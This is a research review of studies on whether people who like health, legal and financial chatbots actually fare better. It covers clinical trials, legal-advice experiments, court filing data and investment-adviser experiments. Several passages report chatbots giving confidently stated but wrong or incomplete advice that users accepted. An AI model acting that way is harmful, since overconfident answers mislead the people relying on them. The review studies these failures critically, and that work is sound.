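A chatbot's question helps only if the user answers it, and users are less likely to answer when the reply is long. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a Google chatbot that asks for context and tested it with people who had their own health questions. In an early round, the chatbot put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only 1 of 10 participants answered any directly. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes the same fault in a reply to a dizzy user, where the one useful next step, a question,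 came after self-care advice and emergency warnings.

Sayres and colleagues then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation. In a blinded comparison, 130 people used both this version and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. Gemini's first reply contained no question in 90% of conversations, while the new chatbot asked a specific question in 88%. People found the new chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and had longer conversations with it (4.5 turns versus 3.7), but they had no clear preference about which to use next time. The layout and the questions changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also measured people's opinions of the conversations, not whether they understood their problem better or chose the right care.

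### Structured intake and clearer answers

A symptom checker such as Ada asks fixed questions instead of giving people a blank message box. In the German experiment, the researchers answered those questions themselves, so the results show how well people used Ada's advice but not whether fixed questions help. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, report that Ada alone chose the right level of care in 19 of the 27 cases (70%), while people who read its advice were right 64.5% of the time. The gap was larger in Oxford, where people who used GPT-4o scored more than 20 points below GPT-4o alone on choice of care. The German task was easier, with three levels of care instead of five and no conversation to manage, so Ada's clearer advice can't explain the whole difference. In interviews with 24 other people who used Ada or ChatGPT, some felt overwhelmed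 by the amount of information, and contradictory recommendations pushed people towards seeing a doctor.

Another approach combines fixed questions with free conversation. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot included the right flowchart in its top three choices 95.3% of the time and followed the steps correctly 99.1% of the time. All the conversations were simulated, however, and in the Oxford study chatbots did far better with simulated patients than with real ones.

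Clearer ranking is the obvious remedy when users are offered two or three conditions and choose almost at random, but none of these researchers tested whether it helps people choose. The closest result comes from the Macquarie team, who told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently the patient needs to be seen. On the rewritten Mount Sinai cases, GPT-5.3 Instant then reached 90.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, up from their best results of 86.7% and 85.8% in the four earlier formats. These gains of two or three points come from a single run and were measured in the models' advice, without any users reading it.

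Clarifying questions may also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, in *Is That Clear?* Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant replied. The researchers planted a mistake in some replies that broke one of the stated requirements. For example, the assistant might ask someone who needed a lock installed within a week whether they wanted to fit it themselves, then recommend one that matched that preference but missed the deadline.

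People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were more likely to miss a mistake when it concerned something the assistant had asked about. Nobody's health was at stake, and a frightened patient might read more closely. But if the same happens with medical advice, Ruth could rate a chatbot higher and find it harder to doubt because it asked about her headache, even if its answer was wrong.

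## What has been measured in real patients?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were imagining an illness. Some researchers have studied people with real symptoms, including more than 2,000 in one randomised trial. They mostly recorded how patients felt about a conversation, how long a consultation took, or what patients said they planned to do. They collected little data on whether anyone recovered faster or came to harm.

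### The PreA trial

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist visit, at two large hospitals in western China. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital without seeing a general practitioner, so the specialist has no referral letter. The patient types or speaks to PreA on a phone for about three and a half minutes. PreA then writes the specialist a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. It ran on an OpenAI model the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini, presumably GPT-4o mini from 2024.

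From February to April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,138 people to use PreA alone, use it with a staff member's help, or not use it. They analysed data from 2,069 of them, about a fifth of whom were relatives or carers answering for a patient. The 111 participating specialists worked in 24 fields. For patients who had not used PreA, the specialist received a report giving only the patient's age and sex.

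Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA by themselves and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7% (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). Help from staff made no significant difference. Specialists saved about 76 seconds per patient but spent 11 more seconds reading the longer report. Patients spent more time in total, because talking to PreA took longer than the time it saved in the consultation. The researchers recruited them in waiting rooms, though, so the extra time probably mattered little to most of them.

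Participating specialists saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues outside the trial. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors who work quickly may have been more likely to join.

After the visit, patients and specialists gave scores from 1 to 5.

| Mean score | Used PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Patients: ease of communication | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Patients: doctor's attentiveness | 3.87 | 3.36 |
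| Patients: personal regard shown by the doctor | 4.02 | 3.43 |
| Patients: satisfaction | 3.99 | 3.41 |
| Patients: acceptability in future | 3.79 | 2.81 |
| Specialists: how much the report helped | 3.69 | 1.73 |

The communication scores describe the visit to the specialist, as *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* notes, so they don't show whether patients could judge PreA's own suggestions. Patients felt doctors were more attentive even though the consultations were more than a minute shorter. A doctor who has already read the history may be able to skip the routine questions and start with what worries the patient.

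But the patients knew which group they were in, and people given something new may rate the whole experience more favorably. Tao and colleagues reply that objective results, such as consultation times, support the same conclusion. This adds only a little support, because specialists could tell from the report who had used PreA and may have sped up those visits. The specialists' own scores are also weak evidence, since almost any report would be more helpful than one giving only age and sex.

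The researchers judged PreA's accuracy by comparing its reports with the specialists' notes for 576 patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare, so the two agreed in at least 92% of the cases that could be compared. However, the specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so some of this agreement may come from doctors accepting its suggestions.

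The researchers checked whether doctors were copying PreA by training a program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used it from those of patients who had not. The program did little better than chance, and the specialists recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in both groups. These results are some evidence that doctors were not copying PreA, but they also suggest that PreA did little to change patients' health, because treatment was much the same with or without it.

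The trial could not have detected an effect on health because Tao and colleagues collected no data on symptoms, return visits, hospital admissions or diagnoses that later proved wrong. They call for trials with longer follow-up.

### Handing over to a doctor

Everyone who used PreA already had a specialist to see, so nobody had to choose between staying at home and going to hospital, a choice that participants in the Oxford experiment got wrong more than half the time. The specialist also identified the patient's condition, whereas the Oxford participants had to pick the right one from a short list and did barely better than chance.

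If Ruth told PreA that she had a terrible headache but not how suddenly it began, its report might suggest migraine. The specialist would probably ask about the onset and send her for a scan, but at home she would have only the chatbot's answer.

Even with a doctor involved, some risks remain. A specialist with three minutes may accept the first suggested diagnosis and stop looking, and a patient reassured by the chatbot may skip the appointment. But a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten could be useful to a doctor and dangerous to someone using it alone, so good results from PreA are not evidence that people can safely rely on ChatGPT at home.

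### Google's clinic study

The 98 patients in Google's study at a Boston primary care clinic also saw a doctor in the end, and the supervision was much closer. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after that.

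Between April and November 2025, patients talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies, so someone with Ruth's headache should not have been in the study. AMIE asked about the problem and then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript. Another physician watched each chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was at risk.

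No physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons. Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervisor stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats, and that Google's parent company funded the study.

On most questions, a majority of patients rated AMIE favourably. The two exceptions were whether it would keep their information confidential and whether it was honest and trustworthy, where more patients gave neutral answers. Patients' attitudes to AI in general also improved after the chat and remained better after they had seen the doctor. But patients rated AMIE after the supervising physician had talked to them and corrected any errors, so the scores partly reflect that conversation.

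Eight weeks after the visits, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). Its first suggestion matched for 55 (56%). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* used the lower figure, reporting a match in more than half of cases. A list that includes the right diagnosis would be more useful to a doctor, who can work through seven possibilities, than to a patient at home.

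AMIE may also have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to mark it. For 52 patients, the diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and the doctor who saw the patient had often read AMIE's list first. Doctors who had read AMIE's material and completed a survey thought that it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of 44 visits. AMIE did somewhat better in the cases without a confirming test, as would be expected if it had influenced those diagnoses, although those cases may have been easier.

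Physicians who did not know the source judged AMIE's lists of diagnoses and its treatment plans to be about as good overall as the doctors'. They found the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so this comparison did not test what people would do with them.

*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) is Google's October announcement that a study of its AI system AMIE had been published in the journal. In interviews, patients and doctors said AMIE had helped them talk to each other. But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell whether visits went better than they would have without AMIE. The study also didn't measure whether patients recovered.

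The AMIE study collected both ratings and a checked diagnosis for the same people, which studies of real patients usually don't do. Researchers could use these data to check whether the 10 patients whose diagnosis AMIE missed were less satisfied than the other 88. Ten patients are too few for a firm answer, but a larger study could make the same comparison.

### People advised without a doctor

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom website, from January to August 2025. Users chose the questionnaire in 86% of sessions and the language-model chat in 14%. In both, the same program, which is not a language model, worked out the advice, and users then decided for themselves what to do. The researchers work for Infermedica, which makes Symptomate.

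The table shows how many of the visitors who stated their plans afterwards intended to follow the advice.

| Advice given | Chat | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Look after yourself at home | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine appointment | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Appointment within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Go to an emergency department | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

Chat users seem more willing than questionnaire users to follow the most and least urgent advice, but this difference could easily come from who answered the survey. The survey reached 31% of chat users who finished and 6% of questionnaire users. Nearly half of people who started a chat gave up before getting any advice, compared with about a quarter of those who started the questionnaire, so the chat figures come from the more patient chat users.

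The difference between the rows is more striking. With both tools, people were far more willing to accept advice to stay at home than advice to get help. Only 39 of the 339 chat users told to call an ambulance said they would. If people do what they say they will, Ruth would be more likely to follow a wrong answer telling her to rest than a right one telling her to call an ambulance.

Part of this may have more innocent explanations. Some people may have planned to drive to hospital, which may have counted as not following the advice. The researchers did not know where users lived, so they could not allow for the cost of an ambulance. No clinician reviewed the advice in individual sessions, so some people who ignored it may have been right.

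The study used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label chat users' attitudes to the tool, and did not collect ratings from the users themselves. The share labelled positive rose from 1.3% at the start of the conversation to 18.7% at the end, and the share labelled negative rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. The model was told to treat follow-up questions as a positive sign, so it might have labelled a user positive for asking whether the chatbot was sure.

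For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people and then, in January 2026, surveyed 546 adults in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms in the previous six months. People who rated the AI's explanations one point higher on a five-point scale scored 0.57 points higher on a measure of how well AI had helped them judge their illness. Those with higher scores on that measure also reported taking a more active part in consultations. People who rated the AI highly tended to say that it helped them check and understand their doctor's diagnosis, and those who said so trusted doctors slightly more.

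Ding and Wang measured judgement, which they call "calibrated illness appraisal", by asking people whether AI had helped them see their symptoms in proportion. They did not check those judgements against a medical opinion. The MIT participants who accepted 87% of inaccurate answers as valid might well have scored highly on this measure. Someone who tends to give generous answers would also score high on every scale, which could produce some of these associations.

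The survey also included only people who had seen a health professional in the same six months, though not necessarily about the illness they had discussed with the AI. This excluded anyone who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice and saw no health professional for any other reason. The survey is therefore a poor source on whether AI keeps people away from doctors who could help them.

### Health outcomes and the bromide case

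None of these four studies tracked whether patients got better, although researchers testing therapy chatbots do measure symptoms such as depression. A randomised trial presented in 2026 did measure anxiety, in a test of an AI agent that communicated with prostate cancer patients before surgery. The ASCO Post reports that the agent reduced both the patients' anxiety and their doctors' workload. An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI might reduce anxiety even without a consultation with a doctor.

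Less fear before an operation is a benefit. But a wrong answer can also reduce anxiety, as it might if a chatbot told Ruth she only had a migraine. The surgical patients already had a diagnosis and a medical team, so false reassurance was less dangerous for them than it would be for someone deciding whether to seek care.

Doctors established the harm to the man who swapped table salt for sodium bromide, but his case includes no rating of the advice, and a single case can't show how common such harm is.

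Counting more case reports wouldn't solve this, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases. Bromide poisoning is rare and has a cause that doctors can identify. Someone who arrives at hospital a day late with appendicitis, after a chatbot blamed indigestion, looks like any other late patient unless somebody asks about the chatbot. Case reports therefore probably miss the most ordinary harms, as well as the people who went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to. To estimate how often either happens, researchers would need to link chat histories to medical records for a large group of users, including the many who came to no harm.

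## Does the legal advice that lay people favour serve them better?

Nobody knows whether the litigants who trusted a chatbot most did better or worse than others, because researchers have studied lay people's opinions of AI legal advice and the results of lawsuits separately. Outcomes should be easier to trace in law than in medicine, since courts record who won, lost or settled. In British experiments, lay people were slightly more willing to act on GPT-4o's legal advice than on lawyers' advice, but no expert checked which advice was right. In US federal courts, people without lawyers file far more lawsuits than they did before chatbots became common, and they still almost never win.

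### Three experiments in Britain

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three online experiments with 288 adults. The researchers wrote 18 short legal problems on traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions from a UK legal advice forum on Reddit. GPT-4o answered all of them. Three lawyers, one for each field, also wrote answers, without seeing GPT-4o's. The lawyers were unpaid, and one was also an author of the paper. The researchers asked for short advice and cut passages in which a lawyer only restated the facts.

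Each participant read nine answers by GPT-4o and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each one. In the first experiment, 50 people saw who had written each answer and 50 did not. The second experiment repeated the version that hid who had written the answers, with 78 new people.

| Mean willingness to act (1 to 9) | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
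|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people preferred GPT-4o's advice to the lawyers' by half a point in the first experiment and a quarter of a point in the second. Both gaps are small but unlikely to be due to chance, and people were also fairly willing to act on the lawyers' advice.

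When readers saw the source, the gap shrank to 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. The group that saw the source scored the lawyers 0.56 points higher and GPT-4o 0.19 points higher than the group that didn't. In the American experiment by Ruben and colleagues, lay readers also trusted medical answers more when they believed a physician had written them. But the British evidence that showing the source changed the gap is weak, with a Bayes factor of 1.58.

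In the third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from chance.

In the first two experiments, three GPT-4o answers opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer", which people who didn't know the source might have believed. The researchers deleted these phrases before this last experiment. The phrases probably explain only a little of the preference. They would have had to raise the scores of those three answers by about 1.6 points to produce the whole quarter-point gap in the second experiment, and by about three points to produce the gap in the first.

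### Why people might have preferred GPT-4o

GPT-4o's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so people weren't simply preferring longer answers. GPT-4o's answers were also harder to read. They averaged 72 on Lix, a readability score based on long words and long sentences, while the lawyers' averaged 57. A score of 60 counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complex wording for quality. They also point out that lawyers hedge and give both sides, partly because clients can sue them for negligence, while language models often sound certain. They didn't test either explanation.

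Their examples suggest another possible reason. In one case, a landlord promised a tenant that a dog was fine, then threatened to evict the tenant for keeping one. The lawyer discussed whether a conversation can change a lease, cited a Supreme Court ruling and concluded that it sometimes can. GPT-4o's answer was that the promise might count if the tenant had evidence of it, and that the tenant should get legal advice or contact a housing charity such as Shelter if negotiations failed. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, and only GPT-4o's answer included next steps for the tenant.

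### The missing verdict on accuracy

The researchers did not ask experts whether any of the advice was right, because they were studying how people react to it. They recommend that legal experts check such advice in future. Without such a check, we can't tell whether the preference for GPT-4o is a mistake or a sensible judgement.

In some cases the two answers would lead people to do opposite things. One person was building a metal fence, but the council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that, unless the house is listed or in a protected area, a fence needs no planning permission if it meets national rules, which limit its height but not its material or colour. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice could give up a fence they were entitled to build. GPT-4o mentioned conservation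 areas but did not explain that the answer might depend on whether the house was in one.

In another case, the user gave a garbled name for the law that his father had supposedly broken. The lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to. GPT-4o repeated the garbled name and described an offence of obstructing the road. These two cases can't show how often GPT-4o was wrong, and the lawyers may also have made mistakes. Schneiders and colleagues have published all 36 answers along with every participant's scores. Other lawyers could mark the answers without knowing who wrote them, and comparing their marks with the participants' scores would show whether people were more willing to act on the accurate answers.

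### Whether people check, and what they ask

Outside an experiment, people can check advice before they act on it. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, looked for such checking in 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for real legal problems, and in 5,341 reactions from other users. Most of the accounts mentioned no checking. A minority of people compared the answers of several models, and some asked a Reddit community to review the advice before they acted, where other users pointed out errors and challenged overconfident claims.

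Owens and colleagues conclude that people usually act on AI legal advice because it reads like a lawyer's and reassures them. They state this more strongly than their evidence supports, since people describing a dispute may leave out the dull detail that they looked up the law. But people who post on Reddit are probably more likely than most to ask strangers for a second opinion, so the study may overstate how often people check advice that way. Asking a second chatbot is also a limited check, because models learn from much of the same text and can make the same error.

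In an experiment in the Czech Republic between May and July 2023, Frank Bold, a group that runs a law firm and a free legal advice service, let the public put legal questions to GPT-4. The system searched Frank Bold's guides for relevant passages and gave them to GPT-4 with the question. In *LLMs & Legal Aid*, Kuk and Harasta (2025) analysed 3,847 questions from 1,252 users.

About 70% of the questions contained no facts about the user's situation, and some were a single word, such as "divorce". Many of these users only wanted general information, for which facts may not matter. But 35% of the questions asked what to do, including which procedure to choose, what it would cost and how likely the user was to win. Given these totals, at least 196 questions must have asked for advice without giving any facts. Only 129 gave facts, asked for advice and left the form of the answer open, which is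 roughly how a client talks to a lawyer.

GPT-4o sorted the questions to produce these counts, and nobody checked its sorting. Users also couldn't exchange follow-up messages with GPT-4, so they had no way to supply missing facts. They could rate the answers, but Kuk and Harasta analysed only the questions, not the ratings or the accuracy of the answers. If Frank Bold kept the ratings, its lawyers could still mark a sample of the answers for accuracy and compare their marks with the ratings.

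### What chatbots do now when people ask for legal help

Chatbots now give legal advice more readily than they did then. In most US states, anyone may explain the law in general terms, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested how often chatbots apply the law in this way in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*.

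Researchers collected 65 cases in which courts had found that someone had practised law without a licence, in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. From each case they wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help that the court had found unlawful. They gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, including the ones that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered to free and paying users in July 2026. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained legal advice.

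Newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, did so at a rate 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Between the two releases, Anthropic replaced its published principles for Claude. The 2023 version told the model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Fable 5 is also much more capable, so the new principles may not be the only cause.

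Most responses (81.0%) still suggested seeing a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, and 61.5% firmly recommended it. The typical model's referral rate dropped by 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second. Escher and colleagues report that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

The 58.4% figure measures how often chatbots gave advice, and an answer that breaks the rule may still be sound. An AI model classified the answers, and it agreed with the two human coders less (0.62 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they agreed with each other (0.78).

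Four attorneys each read ten conversations to judge the quality of the advice. All four found that chatbots failed to ask for facts they needed. In conversations about car accidents, for example, some models did not ask about neurological injuries, which clients often fail to mention because they are thinking about broken bones. When homeowners asked how to stop a forced sale of their house, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 suggested strategies such as filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure attorney would first have asked about their finances, since some could have qualified for an alternative or sold the house themselves for more.

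Some of the advice was dangerous in other ways. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, suggested threatening an insurer with an official complaint, which an attorney said might count as extortion. Models listed too few documents for an immigration application, which could lead officials to reject it. One attorney called a chatbot's very specific instructions "[w]orrying in its certainty", and that certainty may make lay readers confident enough to act.

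The attorneys also liked features such as lists of resources and encouragement to seek help. They wrote comments instead of scores, and they had read the court cases first, so they knew how badly earlier clients had fared. Their samples included models from 2023. They compared the chatbots with competent lawyers, whom many of these users could not afford. A fairer test of whether chatbots help would compare them with what people do without a lawyer or a chatbot.

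### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

US federal court records allow a rough before-and-after comparison. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. People representing themselves accounted for about 11% of cases for almost two decades, but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs rather than defendants. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million filings, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose similarly, from 11.33% to 16.94%.

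The growth was largest in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights complaints, and small in patent disputes and other cases that need sustained expertise. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Most of these complaints probably came from lawyers, because the archive that supplied them contains few from people representing themselves.

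Comparing outcomes over time is harder because, among recent lawsuits, only the quick ones have finished, and quick cases may end differently from slow ones. Shah and Levy therefore looked only at cases at least 180 days old, and only at what happened in each case's first 180 days.

| How self-represented cases ended within 180 days | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
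| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side clearly lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side clearly won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people representing themselves still very rarely win. Chatbots may have made their complaints clearer, but Shah and Levy have not measured this and list it as future work. They did measure paperwork, and found that the average self-represented case generated 23.3 entries in the court's log in its first 180 days in mid-2025, up from 16.9 before AI. The number also rose in cases with lawyers.

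Shah and Levy call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the rise in lawsuits. Everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access. The long stability before 2022, the types of case that grew and the spread across nearly all states make AI a likely cause, but something else could have contributed.

The court records are much weaker evidence about whether chatbots help the people who use them, because they do not show which litigants used AI. The stable outcomes could mean chatbots make no difference. They could also hide a benefit, if chatbots help people present their cases but also bring in people with weaker ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 self-represented litigants used to settle, and chatbots raise this to 25. If chatbots also bring in another 100 people with weaker cases, and 15 of them settle, the overall rate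 is still 20%. The mix of cases also changed, which could shift the shares in either direction.

For people who would not otherwise have sued, the right comparison is with not suing. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and some of the people who settled presumably got something they would otherwise have missed. But dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500 a quarter. People whose cases were dismissed may have lost the $405 filing fee and months of effort, and some might have been better off if a chatbot had told them not to sue.

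Other evidence is less favourable to AI users. MLex reports data suggesting that judges dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often than others, and Escher and colleagues cite Cohen-Sasson as evidence that litigants who draft with AI have worse outcomes. Drafting with AI may harm a case, for instance when a chatbot invents a precedent and the judge penalises the litigant for citing it. But people whose cases are too weak for any lawyer to take may also be the most likely to use AI. A randomised trial could separate these explanations.

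### A self-help website for tenants

*Eviction by Design* (Bernal, 2019) describes such a trial of legal self-help in Arizona, though with a website rather than a chatbot. Bernal and Andy Yuan randomly chose which tenants facing eviction in one court would be mailed self-help information. The mailing included a link to a website where tenants could look up their case, learn about possible defences, sign up for reminders and download arguments to use in court. The site also filled in their answers and counterclaims.

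The advice was probably accurate. According to Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self-Help Technologies*, housing attorneys helped design the website's logic, and the team tested prototypes with Arizona tenants and translated everything into Spanish. But Bernal found no evidence that the materials improved attendance or case outcomes. Tenants who received them were significantly more likely to end up owing their landlord more money.

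According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), Hispanic tenants who received the materials were also more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order that lets a landlord remove a tenant. Tenants of corporate landlords who received them were less likely to have their case dismissed.

The researchers' explanation is that the materials changed how tenants and landlords dealt with each other. Without them, Hispanic tenants tended to do better than other tenants, possibly because they responded to an eviction case by paying or settling. The website told them they could fight. Some may have fought hard enough to annoy the landlord but not to win, and the landlord then sought the harshest remedy. Corporate landlords often seem to file for eviction to collect rent. Their tenants were normally 5 percentage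 points more likely than others to have the case dismissed, often after an out-of-court settlement, and resistance may have prevented such settlements.

This fits the results, but the researchers could not observe the landlords' reasons. The materials also did not measurably increase attendance in court, so any extra resistance must have happened elsewhere, for example in written answers or in negotiations. The differences between groups of tenants are less certain than the overall result, because each group is smaller and more comparisons give chance more opportunities. (A later trial in Los Angeles, registered as *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, also takes its outcomes from court records.)

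Unlike an illness, a landlord can react to what a tenant does, so accurate advice about a tenant's rights can leave the tenant worse off if it ignores the landlord's likely response. Landlords also usually have professional help. Fronteras Desk's *Study* reports that in a review of 1,097 eviction cases from 2018 and 2019 in Maricopa County, Arizona, 94% of landlords had attorneys and only two tenants did.

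A chatbot could do better than the website, because it can ask questions and help a tenant plan for the landlord's reply. But the models in the 2026 audit often advised homeowners to fight their lender in court without asking whether they could afford it or were likely to win. To avoid repeating the Arizona result, a chatbot would need to find out, before it drafts a counterclaim, whether the tenant can pay what they owe and whether the landlord would settle.

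## Do satisfied users of financial chatbots choose better investments?

There is little evidence that satisfied users of financial chatbots choose better investments, though few researchers have checked. Investment decisions should be easier to evaluate than legal ones, because an expert can say in advance whether a share suits a person's aims, and economists can calculate a portfolio's expected return and risk. But researchers tend to measure either what people think of the advice or what they do with it. One laboratory study measured both for the same people.

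### Two AI advisers for each person

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 people at a university in autumn 2024 for *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* and had usable data from 60. Participants had to be interested in investing. They received £10 an hour whatever they chose, so they had no money at stake. The AI advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of a family of models that Meta released in 2024.

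Each participant read a story of 150 to 200 words and played the investor it described, who wanted fast-growing healthcare companies, wanted steady dividends, or looked for undervalued companies and could tolerate short-term losses. Each story contained three investment preferences without listing them. The adviser asked questions until it judged that it had covered the necessary topics, which usually took about five minutes. A language model then summarised the answers as a profile.

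The researchers measured how well the adviser had understood by counting how many of the three preferences appeared in the profile. The AI advisers captured 70% on average, compared with 85% for a human financial expert. They did as well as the expert on the growth investor, but captured only 53% of the risk-taker's preferences, about the same as guessing. Some of these failures happened because participants made mistakes, such as confusing growth shares with value shares. The model also sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what the person had said.

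Participants then discussed four shares with the adviser, one at a time, and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had scored each share from 0 to 3, according to how many of the investor's preferences it met. The researchers correlated each participant's ranking with the expert's scores, and the correlation is negative if the participant tended to put the expert's best shares last. A high correlation therefore means that the participant preferred shares that suited the investor, whether or not they were profitable.

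Each participant did this with two versions of the adviser, in random order, and rated each version from 1 to 7 on seven questions. This makes the study unusual, since each person in the Oxford and Queensland experiments on health decisions used only one tool.

Twenty-nine participants compared an adviser that had their profile with one that did not. The other 31 compared two advisers that both had their profile but had different personalities. The researchers instructed one to be extroverted, agreeable and open, with low conscientiousness. They instructed the other to be conscientious and prone to worry, and low in extroversion, agreeableness and openness.

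| Adviser | Agreement with expert, everyone | Agreement, preferences understood | Agreement, preferences not understood | Satisfaction | Would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.11 | – | – | 5.35 | 5.31 |
| Profile | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 5.69 | 5.48 |
| Profile, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 | 5.58 | 5.46 |
| Profile, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 | 5.27 | 4.89 |

### Did personalised advice help?

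Agreement with the expert rose from 0.11 without the profile to 0.31 with it, but Takayanagi and colleagues don't report this gain as statistically significant. When the adviser had captured more than half of a person's preferences, agreement was 0.48, significantly better than without a profile. When it had captured half or fewer, agreement was −0.23. They conclude that personalised advice helps only when the model has captured the person's preferences, and that otherwise it steers people towards the wrong shares.

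That is plausible, but the researchers could not randomly choose whom the adviser understood. Someone who knew what a value share was would have answered the adviser's questions better, and would probably have ranked the shares better with any adviser. The published averages imply that the adviser misunderstood only seven or eight of the 29 people. A group that small could easily average −0.23 by ranking the shares at random, so the evidence that bad profiles actively misled people is weak.

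People gave the adviser that had their profile almost the same score for understanding their needs (5.72) as the one that didn't (5.76). But they gave the personalised adviser a clearly higher score for providing the knowledge they needed. They were also somewhat more satisfied with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

Judging from the averages, people whose adviser had misunderstood them still rated their satisfaction at about 5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.8 among those it had understood. The misunderstood group made much worse decisions, but a company that saw an average of 5.4 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

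### Did people prefer the worse adviser?

The study's best-known result is that people preferred the extroverted adviser to the conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. Their willingness to use it again was 0.58 points higher (p = 0.005), which is convincing even after allowing for the seven questions the study asked. Their satisfaction was also 0.31 points higher, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). They reported more emotional trust in it only when the researchers excluded anyone whom either adviser had misunderstood.

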